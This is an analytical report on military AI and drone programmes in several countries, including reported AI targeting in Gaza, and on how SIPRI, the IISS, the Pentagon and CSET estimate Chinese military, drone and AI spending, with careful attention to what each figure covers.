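Israel's best-known programmes are two targeting systems used in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Israeli intelligence once produced 50 targets in Gaza a year and that a machine produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. Lavender identifies people. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine *+972*, based on six unnamed intelligence officers, that it scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant by comparing their data, such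 as phone use and contacts, with those of known militants. He reported that at its peak the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

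These accounts conflict mainly over whether analysts really checked the names, since a program that combines sources and ranks names could fit either description. The officers' testimony on this point is detailed and comes from several people, but the army has released no records that would let outsiders test it. By the officers' account, Lavender was formally a decision-support system but came close to making the decision in practice.

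Israel doesn't publish the cost of either system. SIPRI put Israel's total military spending in 2025 at $48.3 billion, nearly double the 2022 level. That total covers all of the armed forces, and SIPRI discourages calling such figures "arms spending".

### India

At the launch of 75 military AI products in July 2022, Indian Defence Minister Rajnath Singh quoted Putin's remark about ruling the world. He replied that India did not want to rule the world but needed enough AI that no other country could think of ruling India.

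India's main body for military AI is the Defence AI Project Agency, set up in 2019 to choose and fund projects for the armed forces. The government has earmarked 1 billion rupees a year for it, or about $12 million. India's total military spending in 2025 was $92.1 billion on SIPRI's measure, more than 7,000 times as much. The earmarked sum covers only the agency's projects. The army, navy and air force also pay for AI from their own budgets, and spending on drones is separate from both. India used drones in combat during four days of fighting in May 2025, when it attacked Pakistani air defences with Israeli-made loitering munitions.

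### Britain

In its 2022 defence AI strategy, Britain's defence ministry said it wanted to be the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential defence organisation "for our size". Because the aim is relative to size, Britain could meet it even if the United States and China were far ahead.

Britain's largest recent programme is the Digital Targeting Web, which the government announced in 2025 and wants to have working in 2027. It is meant to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, so that a ship could detect a threat and an aircraft, drone or cyber unit could deal with it. The ministry presented it as a lesson from Ukraine, whose Delta system is the obvious model. The published sum of more than £1 billion pays for the connections and software, but presumably for few of the weapons they would direct. Britain's overall military spending fell by 2 per cent in 2025,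 to $89 billion. British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, which is about as flexible as the American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

### France

When France announced a new defence AI agency, AMIAD, in March 2024, Defence Minister Sébastien Lecornu said that France should be first in Europe in military AI and among the top three in the world. This in effect means aiming for third place, behind the United States and China.

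AMIAD develops AI for the French forces and runs a classified supercomputer so that the military does not have to send its data to foreign companies. Its budget of about €300 million a year covers research, staff and computing, but not most of the drones and weapons that might carry its software. This is around 0.5% of France's military spending, which was $68 billion in 2025. France says it will not build fully autonomous lethal weapons, but since 2021 it has accepted partly autonomous ones that stay under a commander's control, a category that would easily include homing drones like Ukraine's.

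### Leadership, sufficiency and experience

| State | Stated aim | Recent combat use | Published sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No monopoly for anyone else | Extensive, in Ukraine | 17.1 trillion roubles for 2027 | Planned defence spending of every kind |
| Ukraine | Make up for Russia's larger numbers | Extensive | More than $2.6 billion for 2025 | Planned purchases of FPV drones |
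| Israel | "AI superpower" | Extensive, in Gaza | $48.3 billion in 2025 | All military spending |
| India | Enough AI to resist domination | Brief, in 2025 | 1 billion rupees a year | One agency's projects |
| Britain | Best for its size | Little | More than £1 billion | A targeting network |
| France | First in Europe, top three in the world | Little | About €300 million a year | One agency |

Israel and France both claim leadership in military AI, though France claims it only among countries behind the United States and China. India is the clearest example of a state that seeks sufficient capability rather than leadership, and Britain's position is similar. Putin's statements about AI place Russia closer to India than its reputation suggests, but Russia's conduct in Ukraine gives its neighbours good reason to discount those statements.

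These sums can't be used to rank the countries. The French figure is nearly thirty times the Indian one, but they are the budgets of two agencies with different jobs. The countries' stated aims don't match their experience either. Ukraine has said less than France about leading the world, but its forces have tested far more drones against an enemy trying to stop them.

That experience may be less useful elsewhere. Most FPV drones fly 10 to 20 kilometres, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. A war there would require larger drones with longer-range communication links and more expensive sensors, and neither Russia nor Ukraine has had to use such drones to find warships across a wide area of the Pacific. Other armies could more easily copy the habit of changing designs every few weeks in response to reports from the front, though an army at peace has no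 such reports.

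## How China's total military spending is estimated

Each March China announces a single figure for national defence. Foreign researchers then add the military costs that China pays from other parts of the state budget. For 2025 the official figure was about $246.5 billion. SIPRI estimated the total at about $336 billion, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, at about $341 billion.

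In SIPRI's published breakdown of its 2019 estimate, almost nine-tenths of the total came from amounts in Chinese government accounts. Most of the rest, which SIPRI had to estimate, was military research, where much of the PLA's work on AI would probably appear.

### What the official budget shows

China's finance ministry presents the defence budget at the annual session of the legislature. The 2026 budget is 1.9096 trillion yuan ($276.8 billion), according to AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). Tian and Su note in *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (2021) that the government's financial documents typically give only the total for defence.

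In some years the government has also divided the total into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. These breakdowns appear in defence white papers and in short reports to the United Nations. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* lists UN reports with a breakdown for only eight fiscal years, beginning with 2006.

Each of the three lines is broad. The equipment line covers research and testing as well as buying, repairing, transporting and storing weapons. Its share of the budget rose from 33 per cent in 2010 to 41 per cent in 2017, fell to 36.6 per cent in 2022 and reached 42.4 per cent in 2024. Janes' *China announces defence budget increase of 7%* gives the 2024 budget as 1.67 trillion yuan, so the equipment line was roughly 700 billion yuan, or $98 billion. It could include submarines, drones and AI research, but China does not publish a breakdown.

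The budget also leaves out several military costs. CSIS lists some research and development, parts of the space programme, recruitment bonuses for college students and the running costs of provincial bases. The largest separate force is the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary body that handles internal security and would support the PLA in a war. But the budget includes some costs that civilian bodies would pay in many other countries, such as offices for retired senior officers and disaster relief, although other agencies are supposed to reimburse the disaster relief.

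Like other countries, China splits its military costs among ministries. The United States pays for nuclear weapons through its Department of Energy, and India pays for its paramilitary police through its home ministry. But Chinese accounts often lack the detail that lets analysts easily add the missing items to the American defense budget.

### SIPRI's estimate, item by item

SIPRI tries to count all spending on armed forces, military space activities and paramilitary forces that can fight as soldiers, whichever ministry pays. For China, it long relied on a 1999 analysis by Shaoguang Wang, who drew on evidence from the 1980s and 1990s. In their 2021 review for SIPRI, Tian and Su checked each spending item in Wang's analysis against newer Chinese documents. They lowered the estimate of China's 2019 spending from 1,803 billion yuan ($261 billion) to 1,660 billion yuan ($240 billion).

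The table gives both versions in billions of yuan. "Observed" means the new amount comes from a Chinese government document, and "inferred" means researchers calculated it from assumptions.

| Item, 2019 | Old estimate | New estimate | Basis of the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| National defence budget | 1,213 | 1,213 | Observed |
| People's Armed Police | 224.6 | 123.6 | Observed |
| Coast guard | Not included | 11.1 | Inferred |
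| Demobilization and retirement payments | 112.1 | 139.9 | Observed |
| Additional research and development | 173.9 | 172.6 | Inferred |
| Additional military construction | 69.4 | 0.1 | Observed, probably incomplete |
| Arms imports outside the budget | 10.0 | 0.5 | Inferred |
| Arms-industry subsidies | 0 | 0 | Assumed |
| Total | 1,803 | 1,660 | |

The national defence budget makes up 73 per cent of SIPRI's new total. SIPRI uses the official figure unchanged because it accepts government figures unless it has convincing evidence against them. If China misreported the budget, SIPRI's estimate would contain the same error.

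The People's Armed Police accounts for the largest change in SIPRI's estimate. Until a reform in 2017, the force included firefighters, forest guards and gold-mining units, and SIPRI counted all of them as military. The government then moved these units to civilian authorities, and in 2019 the force's reported spending was 40 per cent lower than the year before. The old estimate did not reflect this fall because SIPRI had projected the 2019 figure from the growth of the defence budget. The new estimate uses the amount in the final accounts.

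For the years before 2019, though, Tian and Su inferred the new police figures. They count 75 per cent of the central government's spending on the force and 15 per cent of local governments' spending, because roughly those shares remained after the reform. They assume that the mix of soldiers and firefighters had been about the same for thirty years. In 2025, the central budget for the force was 178.8 billion yuan, but CSIS says that analysts widely believe this understates its full cost.

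*Demobilization and retirement payments* appear in published accounts outside the defence budget. The new figure is higher mostly because Tian and Su added two living allowances for former soldiers, worth 20 billion yuan together. It is debatable whether all these payments belong in a military total. SIPRI's general definition of military expenditure, in *Sources and methods*, includes pensions but excludes demobilization and veterans' benefits. Tian and Su reply that an army can't keep its structure without looking after the people who leave it, but they exclude compensation for disability and death. A stricter reading would remove the resettlement of officers and the larger living allowance, which together come to about 52 billion yuan, or 3 per cent of the total.

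SIPRI based its estimate of China's military construction spending on Wang's estimate, using data from 1949 to 1979, that 5 per cent of the state's capital construction was military. After China stopped publishing the construction series in 2006, SIPRI raised its figure each year in line with economic growth, and by 2019 it had reached 69.4 billion yuan. That was about 700 times the 96 million yuan that Tian and Su later found in an actual budget line for military construction.

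The new figure is probably too low, as Tian and Su acknowledge. China has built runways, hangars and radar stations on artificial islands in the South China Sea, and no published budget line clearly covers that work. One online article put the cost of a single island, Fiery Cross Reef, at 30 billion yuan without explaining the estimate. Tian and Su leave out this sum, which would have added less than 2 per cent to the total even if it were correct and China had paid it all in 2019. SIPRI now puts spending on additional construction at zero from 2023 onwards.

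*Arms-industry subsidies* are also zero in both versions, but this zero is an assumption. Wang had counted 16.5 per cent of all industrial subsidies as military, reasoning that arms makers were at most a third of Chinese industry and that half of their subsidies paid for conversion to civilian production. SIPRI dropped the item from 2010 because the companies had become profitable. Yet China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned arms company, reported 3.3 billion yuan of government subsidies in 2019. It also has civilian customers, and its accounts do not show which business the money supported. Tian and Su consider the military part too small to matter. That is probably right for total military spending, but less certain for spending on military electronics.

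The *coast guard* is new to the estimate. It became part of the People's Armed Police in 2018, and a former naval officer took command that year. Its largest ships carry 76-millimetre guns. China publishes no coast guard budget that SIPRI can use, so Tian and Su start from outside estimates of about 11.2 billion yuan a year for 2011 to 2015 and count half of that as military. They then scale this amount with the number of ships, which rose from 333 in 2015 to 550 in 2019, so a small patrol boat raises the estimate as much as a large cutter. They give the growth rate as 16 per cent a year, but compounding at that rate gives 10.1 billion yuan for 2019, not their 11.1 billion. The difference is tiny compared with the total estimate of 1,660 billion yuan, but it shows that the coast guard figure is rough.

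Many Western publications stated that China paid for *arms imports* from a special account outside the budget. Tian and Su found that almost all of these publications either cited Wang or assumed the claim was true, and that Wang's own sources did not establish it. They therefore phased the item out of their estimate, and it reached zero in 2020.

### How much comes from Chinese accounts

In SIPRI's new estimate for 2019, about 184 billion yuan, or 11 per cent of the total, is inferred. The other 89 per cent comes from figures that the Chinese government published, which SIPRI regroups under a wider definition of military spending. SIPRI still uses this method, and its sources for 2021 include finance-ministry documents on the general budget, the People's Armed Police and science spending.

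SIPRI's estimate is easy to check because anyone who reads Chinese can look up most of the amounts. However, SIPRI has no way to find military spending that is missing from every published account. In a 2006 report, the US–China Policy Foundation broadly agreed with SIPRI's list of items and added others, such as local government support for the PLA and some university costs for officers. It concluded that there was too little information for a reasonable estimate of the total.

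Many analysts think the official budget covers a larger share of China's military spending than it once did. Tian and Su point out that the budget grew tenfold between 2000 and 2019, so the PLA needed less money from other sources. SIPRI's revised estimate of total spending was 1.52 times the official budget in 2000, but only 1.34 times in 2010 and 1.37 times in 2019.

The components behind those ratios make the improvement look less certain. Between 2000 and 2010, the armed police, demobilization payments and additional research together grew from 25 to 33 per cent of the official budget. The overall ratio fell because arms imports, construction, subsidies and the PLA's commercial earnings dropped from 27 per cent of the budget to about 1 per cent. SIPRI estimated all four, and the review had just shown that two of those estimates were unreliable. China did buy fewer Russian weapons by 2010,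 so some of the fall is real, but it is hard to tell how much.

### The totals for 2024 and 2025

The main estimates for the same year are fairly close to one another. The table gives them in billions of dollars, with the ratio to the official budget in brackets.

| Year | Official budget | SIPRI | IISS | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 231 | 314 (1.36) | 325 (1.41) | 305–377 (1.32–1.63) |
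| 2025 | About 246.5 | 336 (1.36) | 341 (1.38) | No figure in its 2025 report |

The ratios for 2025 depend slightly on the exchange rate. CSIS values the official budget at $244.8 billion using the rate on the day of the announcement and $250.3 billion using the average rate for the year. This $5.5 billion difference is as large as the gap between the SIPRI and IISS estimates. SIPRI converts at the average rate, so its estimate is most fairly compared with $250.3 billion, which lowers its ratio from 1.36 to 1.34. All these figures use market exchange rates, whereas some of the much higher estimates, near $700 billion, also adjust for lower prices in China.

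The agreement between SIPRI and IISS is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because the two institutes share some of their sources. Both read the same Chinese documents, so they are likely to overlook the same things. Tian and Su also took their count of coast guard ships from the IISS yearbook, *The Military Balance*, and drew on an IISS paper for the coast guard's costs and for their doubts about arms imports. SIPRI's 2021 revision brought its estimates much closer to those of IISS, lowering its figure for 2018 from $254 billion to $233 billion, compared with the IISS estimate of $225 billion.

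The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) put China's actual military spending in 2024 at 32 to 63 per cent above the announced budget of about $231 billion, which implies between $305 billion and $377 billion. SIPRI's *Unprecedented rise in global military expenditure* (2025) gave $314 billion for the same year, near the bottom of that range.

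SIPRI (2026) has since replaced all its earlier data, so its figure for China's 2024 spending may have changed a little. The newer fact sheet reports that the United States spent 3.2 times as much as China in 2024. Dividing SIPRI's earlier American total of $997 billion by 3.2 gives about $312 billion, so the Chinese figure is probably still within the Pentagon's range.

Applying the same percentages to the 2025 budget would give $325 billion to $402 billion. The Pentagon's report does not support those numbers, because the gap may have changed from one year to the next.

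The Pentagon's estimates have varied widely. In 2002 it reported that China's real spending might be up to four times the official figure. For 2019 it estimated about $200 billion, only 14 per cent above the official budget and well below SIPRI's $240 billion. Tian and Su took this narrowing gap as a sign that the official budget had become more complete. But according to the Heritage Foundation's *China's Defense Budget Is Bigger Than You Think*, the Pentagon's December 2024 report put that year's spending 40 to 90 per cent above the official figure. China-US Focus reported that the Pentagon's maximum was almost $450 billion.

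A year later, the Pentagon's maximum estimate for 2024 was $377 billion, about $70 billion lower. Both reports covered the same year of Chinese spending, so the drop reflects a revised estimate rather than a change in spending. Citing the Pentagon for a gap of 90 per cent therefore means using a figure it has effectively withdrawn, though not explicitly.

SIPRI prints China's total, $336 billion, in brackets to mark it as an estimate, but authors who cite the figure usually omit the brackets. SIPRI also advises readers to use its data mainly to follow one country over time. This is sensible advice for China, because an item that SIPRI wrongly includes every year distorts the growth rate much less than the total. SIPRI's finding that Chinese military spending grew by 7.4 per cent after inflation in 2025 is therefore probably more reliable than the total.

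### Why research spending is so hard to see

The Chinese government said in its 2010 defence white paper that the equipment line of the defence budget covers military research. Tian and Su cite evidence that other parts of the state budget also fund it. China does not publish how much of the equipment line goes to research or how much research funding comes from outside the defence budget, so SIPRI estimates the outside funding indirectly.

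SIPRI starts with the central government's spending on science and technology. Civilian agencies disclose what they receive in annual reports, and SIPRI used those for 2011 to 2014 to work out their share. It assumes that the rest goes to agencies with military or security roles, which publish nothing, and that 90 per cent of this undisclosed money is military. The result for 2011 was 95.3 billion yuan. SIPRI then raises that amount each year at the same rate as central science and technology spending, giving 172.6 billion yuan for 2019. This was the largest item added to the official budget and about a tenth of the total, though SIPRI calls such figures "educated guesswork".

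The most doubtful step is the assumption that 90 per cent of the undisclosed money is military, but an error in it would have little effect on the estimate of China's total military spending. If only half of the money were military, the research item for 2019 would fall from 172.6 billion yuan to about 96 billion, and SIPRI's total would fall by less than 5 per cent, from 1,660 billion to about 1,583 billion. The ratio of that total to the official budget would be 1.31 instead of 1.37. If all the money were military, the ratio would be 1.38.

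The difference between the 50 and 90 per cent assumptions matters far more for estimates of AI spending than for estimates of the total. It is about 77 billion yuan ($11 billion), roughly six times the $1.8 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI in fiscal 2024. China's military AI programme could be several times larger or smaller than an analyst believes without visibly changing SIPRI's total.

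The real amount could be higher or lower than SIPRI's figure. In a commentary from before the 2021 revision, a SIPRI researcher called the estimate for additional research "rather large" and noted that it would give China one of the world's highest ratios of research to procurement. The researcher was therefore "very sceptical" of claims that China's true military spending was double the official figure. This argument still has some force, since the revision barely changed the research item. But a higher figure is still possible, because China may spend an unusually large amount on research while it tries to catch up with the United States.

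The method is also poorly suited to detecting a shift towards AI spending. SIPRI based its fixed military share on data from 2011 to 2014, several years before China published its national AI plan. If the government has since moved science money from civilian agencies to secret military ones, the estimate doesn't reflect the change. If the military agencies have moved money from rocket engines to machine learning, for example, the total would stay the same even with perfect data.

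Tian and Su also considered a yearly comparison between the central government's reported science spending and the sum of its agencies' reports, which might have caught the first kind of shift. They rejected this method because they knew too little about which agencies report and wanted figures that were consistent over time.

SIPRI's estimate also excludes any military research funded by local governments, which by 2018 provided more than three-fifths of all government spending on science and technology. Tian and Su suggest that this leaves out about 3.5 billion yuan, assuming that local governments fund about the same share of military research as of ordinary defence, around 2 per cent. That share may be too low for AI, since a city with no reason to pay for tanks may still want to support a local software company that also works for the PLA.

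SIPRI's estimate covers government spending, so it excludes what private companies spend themselves. If a Chinese drone maker develops navigation software at its own expense, that cost enters SIPRI's total only if the PLA later buys the product. It is then counted within equipment spending, as part of the drone's price.

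## What SIPRI publishes and whether it covers Chinese drones

SIPRI estimates that China's military spending was $336 billion in 2025. That total should include most of what the PLA pays for drones, but SIPRI does not appear to publish a separate figure for them. Two web searches in December 2026 for SIPRI estimates of Chinese spending on drones, autonomous systems and military AI found no such figure. They also found no article crediting SIPRI with one, so that mistake may be less common than its reputation suggests. The searches did not cover SIPRI's databases or its website's own search tool, so a less visible publication could contain a figure, though the way SIPRI collects its data makes that unlikely.

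SIPRI studies each part of the subject. Its 2025 yearbook includes separate chapters on military spending, arms production, arms transfers, and missiles and armed drones (SIPRI, 2025). It has also published reports on bias in military AI and on international policy towards autonomous weapons. A writer who remembers this coverage could easily assume that SIPRI has also estimated how much China spends on military drones and AI.

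### Three data sets

| SIPRI data set | Unit | Includes drones the PLA buys from Chinese makers? | Separates drones from other weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military expenditure | Dollars | Yes, as far as the estimate captures the spending | No |
| Arms transfers | Number of weapons, and an index of volume | No | Yes, for larger drones |
| Arms-company revenues | Dollars | Yes, if the maker is among the 100 largest arms companies | No |

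Only the transfer data separate drones from other weapons, and they leave out everything China buys from its own factories. The other two datasets include the PLA's purchases but give only totals for whole countries or companies. SIPRI could not calculate China's drone spending by combining the three, because none shows how much of the PLA's domestic purchasing goes to drones.

### An index that looks like money

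The arms-transfer database covers major weapons that one state, rebel force or international organization supplies to another. SIPRI records how many weapons a buyer ordered and received, then converts the deliveries into a *trend-indicator value* (TIV), a common unit for adding up different kinds of weapons, such as fighters and frigates. SIPRI starts with the known production costs of a core set of weapons and places others on the same scale by comparing features such as weight, range, payload and electronics. A second-hand weapon counts for 40 per cent of a new one, or 66 per cent if the supplier has substantially refurbished it.

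In 2025, for example, the United States delivered six F-15 fighters to Qatar. SIPRI values each at 75 million TIV, so the delivery came to 450 million. France delivered four used Rafale fighters to Croatia. SIPRI values a new Rafale at 55 million TIV and a used one at 22 million, so that delivery came to 88 million, regardless of what Croatia paid.

SIPRI warns against comparing these values with military expenditure or GDP. If a writer drops the abbreviation, 450 million TIV can look like $450 million. The database also contains some real prices, because SIPRI's comments on a deal can include its financial value. A reader might find a dollar figure for Chinese drones there, but it would be the price of one export contract.

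The database also covers only drones with a loaded weight of at least 150 kilograms, which excludes the small quadcopters that both armies fly in Ukraine. SIPRI's *Coverage*, apparently an older page, sets the minimum for reconnaissance drones at 20 kilograms, so counts from different years may follow different rules.

SIPRI classes loitering munitions and one-way attack drones as missiles, regardless of weight. The Israeli Harpy therefore counts as a missile, as do the attack drones that Iran sent to Russia. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic et al., 2026) lists the Iranian drones as "one-way attack drones and other missiles". A count of drones from this database therefore omits most of the types that have drawn attention to drone warfare since 2022.

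### How many armed drones China has exported

The best-known SIPRI figure for Chinese drones is a count of exports. Wezeman, Fleurant and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2018*, found that China delivered 153 armed drones to 13 countries from 2014 to 2018, up from 10 drones to 2 countries in the previous five years. DefenseMirror's *China Moves to Number One Spot in Combat Drone Export* (2019) reported this as growth of 1,430 per cent, which is correct, but the percentage is so large partly because the earlier total was only ten.

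China's total arms exports grew by only 2.7 per cent over the same period. Armed drones from all suppliers made up less than 0.4 per cent of global arms transfers, while China's share of all transfers was 5.2 per cent. Even if China had supplied all of those drones, they would have made up less than 8 per cent of its arms exports.

Later counts from SIPRI's data are higher, but they don't all measure the same thing.

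| Period | Chinese armed drones | Countries | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–13 | 10 | 2 | Deliveries |
| 2014–18 | 153 | 13 | Deliveries |
| Roughly 2013–22 | 282 | 17 | Deliveries |
| All years to early 2025 | 415 | 17, plus an unknown number for Ethiopia | Orders |

The figure of 282 comes from an agency story that LatestLY carried in 2023. The 415 is the sum of each country's approximate orders, which *The Sky's the Limit* (Madhavan, 2025) took from SIPRI's database. They include 103 drones for Pakistan, 85 for Saudi Arabia, 50 for the United Arab Emirates and 42 for Egypt. The difference between 153 and 415 does not show that exports nearly tripled, because the larger number covers a longer period and can include drones that China has not delivered.

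The figures for deliveries suggest much steadier trade. China delivered about 31 armed drones a year from 2014 to 2018. CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, an extract from the same database, lists 163 strike-capable drones for 2008 to 2018, which matches the total for the two SIPRI periods. Subtracting those from the 282 leaves about 120 for 2019 to 2022, or 30 a year. This estimate is rough because SIPRI revises old entries and the exact start of the "past decade" is unclear, but it gives no sign that the growth of 2014 to 2018 continued. Madhavan now considers Turkey the largest exporter, whereas SIPRI's 2019 fact sheet and the 2023 story named China.

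Manufacturers also publish their own counts. *Chinese Combat Drones Secure Global Market Lead in Counterterrorism* (Seibo, 2025) reports that the China Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics, which makes the Caihong (Rainbow) series, has sold more than 200 medium and large combat drones to over ten countries. SIPRI's count presumably includes many of these already, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

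In their 2026 fact sheet, George and colleagues give no number for Chinese drones. They report that China supplied 5.6 per cent of the world's arms exports in 2021–25 and sent 61 per cent of its arms exports to Pakistan.

None of these counts measures what the PLA buys, and exports are a poor guide to what a military owns. From 2014 to 2018 the United States exported five armed drones, all to Britain, and China exported about thirty times as many, but American forces operated hundreds of their own. The database is also becoming less informative about the PLA's other equipment, because it excludes weapons bought at home and China now makes more of its own. China's arms imports were 72 per cent lower in 2021–25 than in the previous five years.

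### What arms-company revenues include

SIPRI's ranking of the 100 largest arms companies includes sales to the PLA. According to Xinhua, SIPRI counts sales of military goods and services to both domestic and foreign customers. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Lopes da Silva, 2026) puts the 100 companies' combined arms revenues at a record $766 billion in 2025.

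Eight Chinese companies in the ranking earned a combined $98 billion, according to Sputnik's *中国八家公司进入2025年全球百强军工企业* (2026), a Russian state media report on the SIPRI data. The equipment line of China's official defence budget also came to roughly $98 billion in 2024, but this is a coincidence, and the two figures don't confirm each other. The companies' revenues include exports and leave out smaller suppliers, while the equipment line also covers research, repairs and storage.

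The largest of the eight, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), had arms revenues of $21.2 billion. An AVIC subsidiary developed the Wing Loong drones, but AVIC also builds China's fighters, and the ranking combines them in one figure. China Electronics Technology Group, with $20.3 billion, is probably closer to military AI because it specializes in electronics and information systems, but its revenue covers much more than AI, including communications equipment.

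Even AVIC's total is uncertain. Defense News, a trade publication, put AVIC's defence revenue at $32.2 billion in its ranking for 2025, 52 per cent above SIPRI's figure, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026). The two rankings differ by only 6 per cent for the American company Lockheed Martin. They may cover different financial years, but that would hardly explain why the gap is so much larger for AVIC. More likely, SIPRI and Defense News count different shares of AVIC's business as military.

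Revenues can also fall while military spending rises. According to an IISS analysis reported by the Polish newspaper, revenues fell at four of China's seven big state arms groups even though Chinese defence spending had risen by 32 per cent over five years, adjusted for inflation. The IISS attributes the fall to purges of company managers and pressure from the PLA for lower prices. If the PLA bargains down the price of a drone, it can buy more drones while the manufacturer earns less.

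The revenues of specialist companies are a somewhat clearer guide to demand for AI. SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) reports that the American firms Anduril and Palantir entered the ranking for the first time, with arms revenues up by 115 and 67 per cent respectively. But older arms makers such as BAE Systems and RTX are also adding AI to their products, and their revenue figures do not show how much of it customers are buying.

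### Forecasts and civilian investment

Consultancies sell forecasts of what customers will spend on a product, such as military drones in China. A typical forecast starts with an estimate of current sales and applies a growth rate. If the Chinese market were worth $3 billion in 2026, it would reach $6.4 billion by 2034 at 10 per cent annual growth, or $9.2 billion at 15 per cent. A headline might then present the higher number as China's planned investment, although no Chinese official has approved it. The market figure may also include exports or sales to the police.

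Drone makers' total revenues are an even poorer guide to military spending, because much of the industry's business is civilian. Some of those civilian products reach battlefields, but a Chinese drone that ends up in Ukraine adds to its maker's revenue without costing the PLA anything. SpaceWar reported in 2026 that Beijing restricts exports of dual-use drones, but that the overlap between commercial and military technology makes the rules hard to enforce. Visitors to a drone exhibition in Shenzhen included a Russian looking for interceptors and three Ukrainians.

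Figures for AI investment across the whole economy include data centres, commercial software and start-ups. The 10 trillion yuan in China's 2017 AI plan is a target for the size of AI-related industries in 2030, not a sum the government promised to spend. Treating it as a military budget would imply that China spends about five times its entire 2026 defence budget on AI. Civilian investment matters to military strength, particularly under military-civil fusion, but it includes a great deal that the PLA will never use.

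### The order for a million drones

One widely repeated number comes from a boast by an unnamed representative of Poly Technologies, a state-owned arms company. Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones* quotes the representative as saying the company had an order for "almost a million drones for our government" and was turning other clients away. The article describes the order as one for lightweight kamikaze drones, due by 2026, but the quotation doesn't include the type or the date. The representative may have mentioned them elsewhere in the conversation, but the article also states that the specific type remains undisclosed.

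The claim became firmer as it spread. On the Indonesian forum Kaskus, the user kissmybutt007 reposted the article as *Militer China Pesan 1 Juta Drone Kamikaze Dari Poly Technologies* ("Chinese military orders 1 million kamikaze drones from Poly Technologies"). This title omitted "almost" and replaced "our government" with the military. *Threat Alarm*, on the Indian site Alpha Defense, reported that China was acquiring a million loitering munitions. By October 2025, the drone news site DroneXL (2025) was stating as fact that "China is ordering a million kamikaze drones" and contrasting this with American delays.

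These versions all appear to repeat the same remark, so they count as one source. The representative had an obvious interest in making the company sound busy. An order for a million small drones is plausible, since Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, but the remark is weak evidence that the PLA ordered a million of any particular weapon.

In the Sino Defence Forum thread *Chinese MALE, HALE (and rotary, small, suicide) UAV/UCAV*, Biscuits and other users then tried to estimate the cost. A million small FPV drones at $500 to $1,000 each would cost between $500 million and $1 billion. At $15,000 each, which the thread suggests as a minimum for larger drones like Iran's Shahed, a million would cost $15 billion. The users were openly guessing, and some doubted that the order could be for the larger type. If the $15 billion figure were quoted without that discussion, it would look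 like an estimate of Chinese spending.

Readers could attribute such a figure to SIPRI by honest mistake. In April 2025, for example, AsiaNews (2025) described China's plans for drones and uncrewed submarines shortly before quoting a SIPRI researcher on the country's rising military spending, so a hurried reader could think SIPRI was the source for both.

### Checking a figure

It helps to know who did the counting. Poly Technologies' representative had a commercial interest, whereas SIPRI publishes its methods. A newspaper that cites SIPRI may have changed the unit or dropped a qualification, so it is a third kind of source.

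The next step is to establish whether a drone figure covers orders or deliveries, exports or the PLA's own purchases, and whether it includes one-way attack drones. The year also matters, because a contract signed in one year may lead to deliveries and payments over several more, and a forecast for 2034 is not a record of spending.

Finally, a sum of money needs a currency and a price year. SIPRI gives the 2025 company revenues in 2025 dollars and adjusts the growth rates for inflation, so subtracting an old report's total from the 2025 total will not reproduce SIPRI's published growth. The million-drone order has no published price, and any dollar value for it depends on a guess about which drone China ordered.

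## Estimates of military AI spending from Chinese contracts

SIPRI publishes no figure for China's spending on military AI, but CSET, a Georgetown research centre, has estimated one from Chinese procurement notices. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) reports that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. It also gives an upper figure of $2.7 billion from earlier CSET work.

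The known prices of the contracts behind the lower figure totaled only about $49 million. The contracts date from 2020, so the range is a historical estimate, and no later one appears to have replaced it.

### What CSET counted

Chinese military units and state-owned arms companies publish notices when they need something, invite bids or choose a supplier. CSET collected 66,207 of these notices from 30 March to 1 December 2020. Of these, 21,086 were contract awards, and 18,354 of those were public, with details such as the buyer, the supplier and sometimes the price. The public awards ranged from toilet seats and ball bearings to finished CH-4 combat drones. Most of the other awards were marked confidential or secret.

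To find the AI contracts, Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the titles of the public awards for 14 terms, including "algorithm", "unmanned", "intelligent", "prediction" and "robot". They then read the names and descriptions of the 523 matches and removed 180 with no clear link to AI, such as contracts for "intelligent" welding systems, automatic drilling equipment and moulds for making drones. The remaining 343 made up 1.9 per cent of the public awards.

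CSET used a broad definition of AI that included off-the-shelf drones, intelligent weather monitoring, intelligent power distribution, and a research project on algorithms that work out from seismic waves how deep a projectile has penetrated. Chinese defence engineers often mix up the terms for uncrewed and autonomous systems, and the notices contain few technical details, so CSET found it hard to separate remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones. Vehicles accounted for 121 of the 343 contracts, or 35 per cent, and most of these were for aircraft. CSET's AI figure therefore includes some drones, and adding a separate estimate of drone spending to it would count those drones twice.

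The researchers also sorted the contracts by use, such as intelligence analysis, maintenance or electronic warfare. They checked this sorting with Elicit, an AI research assistant built on GPT-3. Elicit's labels matched theirs in half of the cases at first, and in 62 per cent after one researcher reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels. The breakdown by use is therefore rough, but moving a contract from one use to another does not change the 1.9 per cent figure.

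### From 1.9 per cent to $1.6 billion

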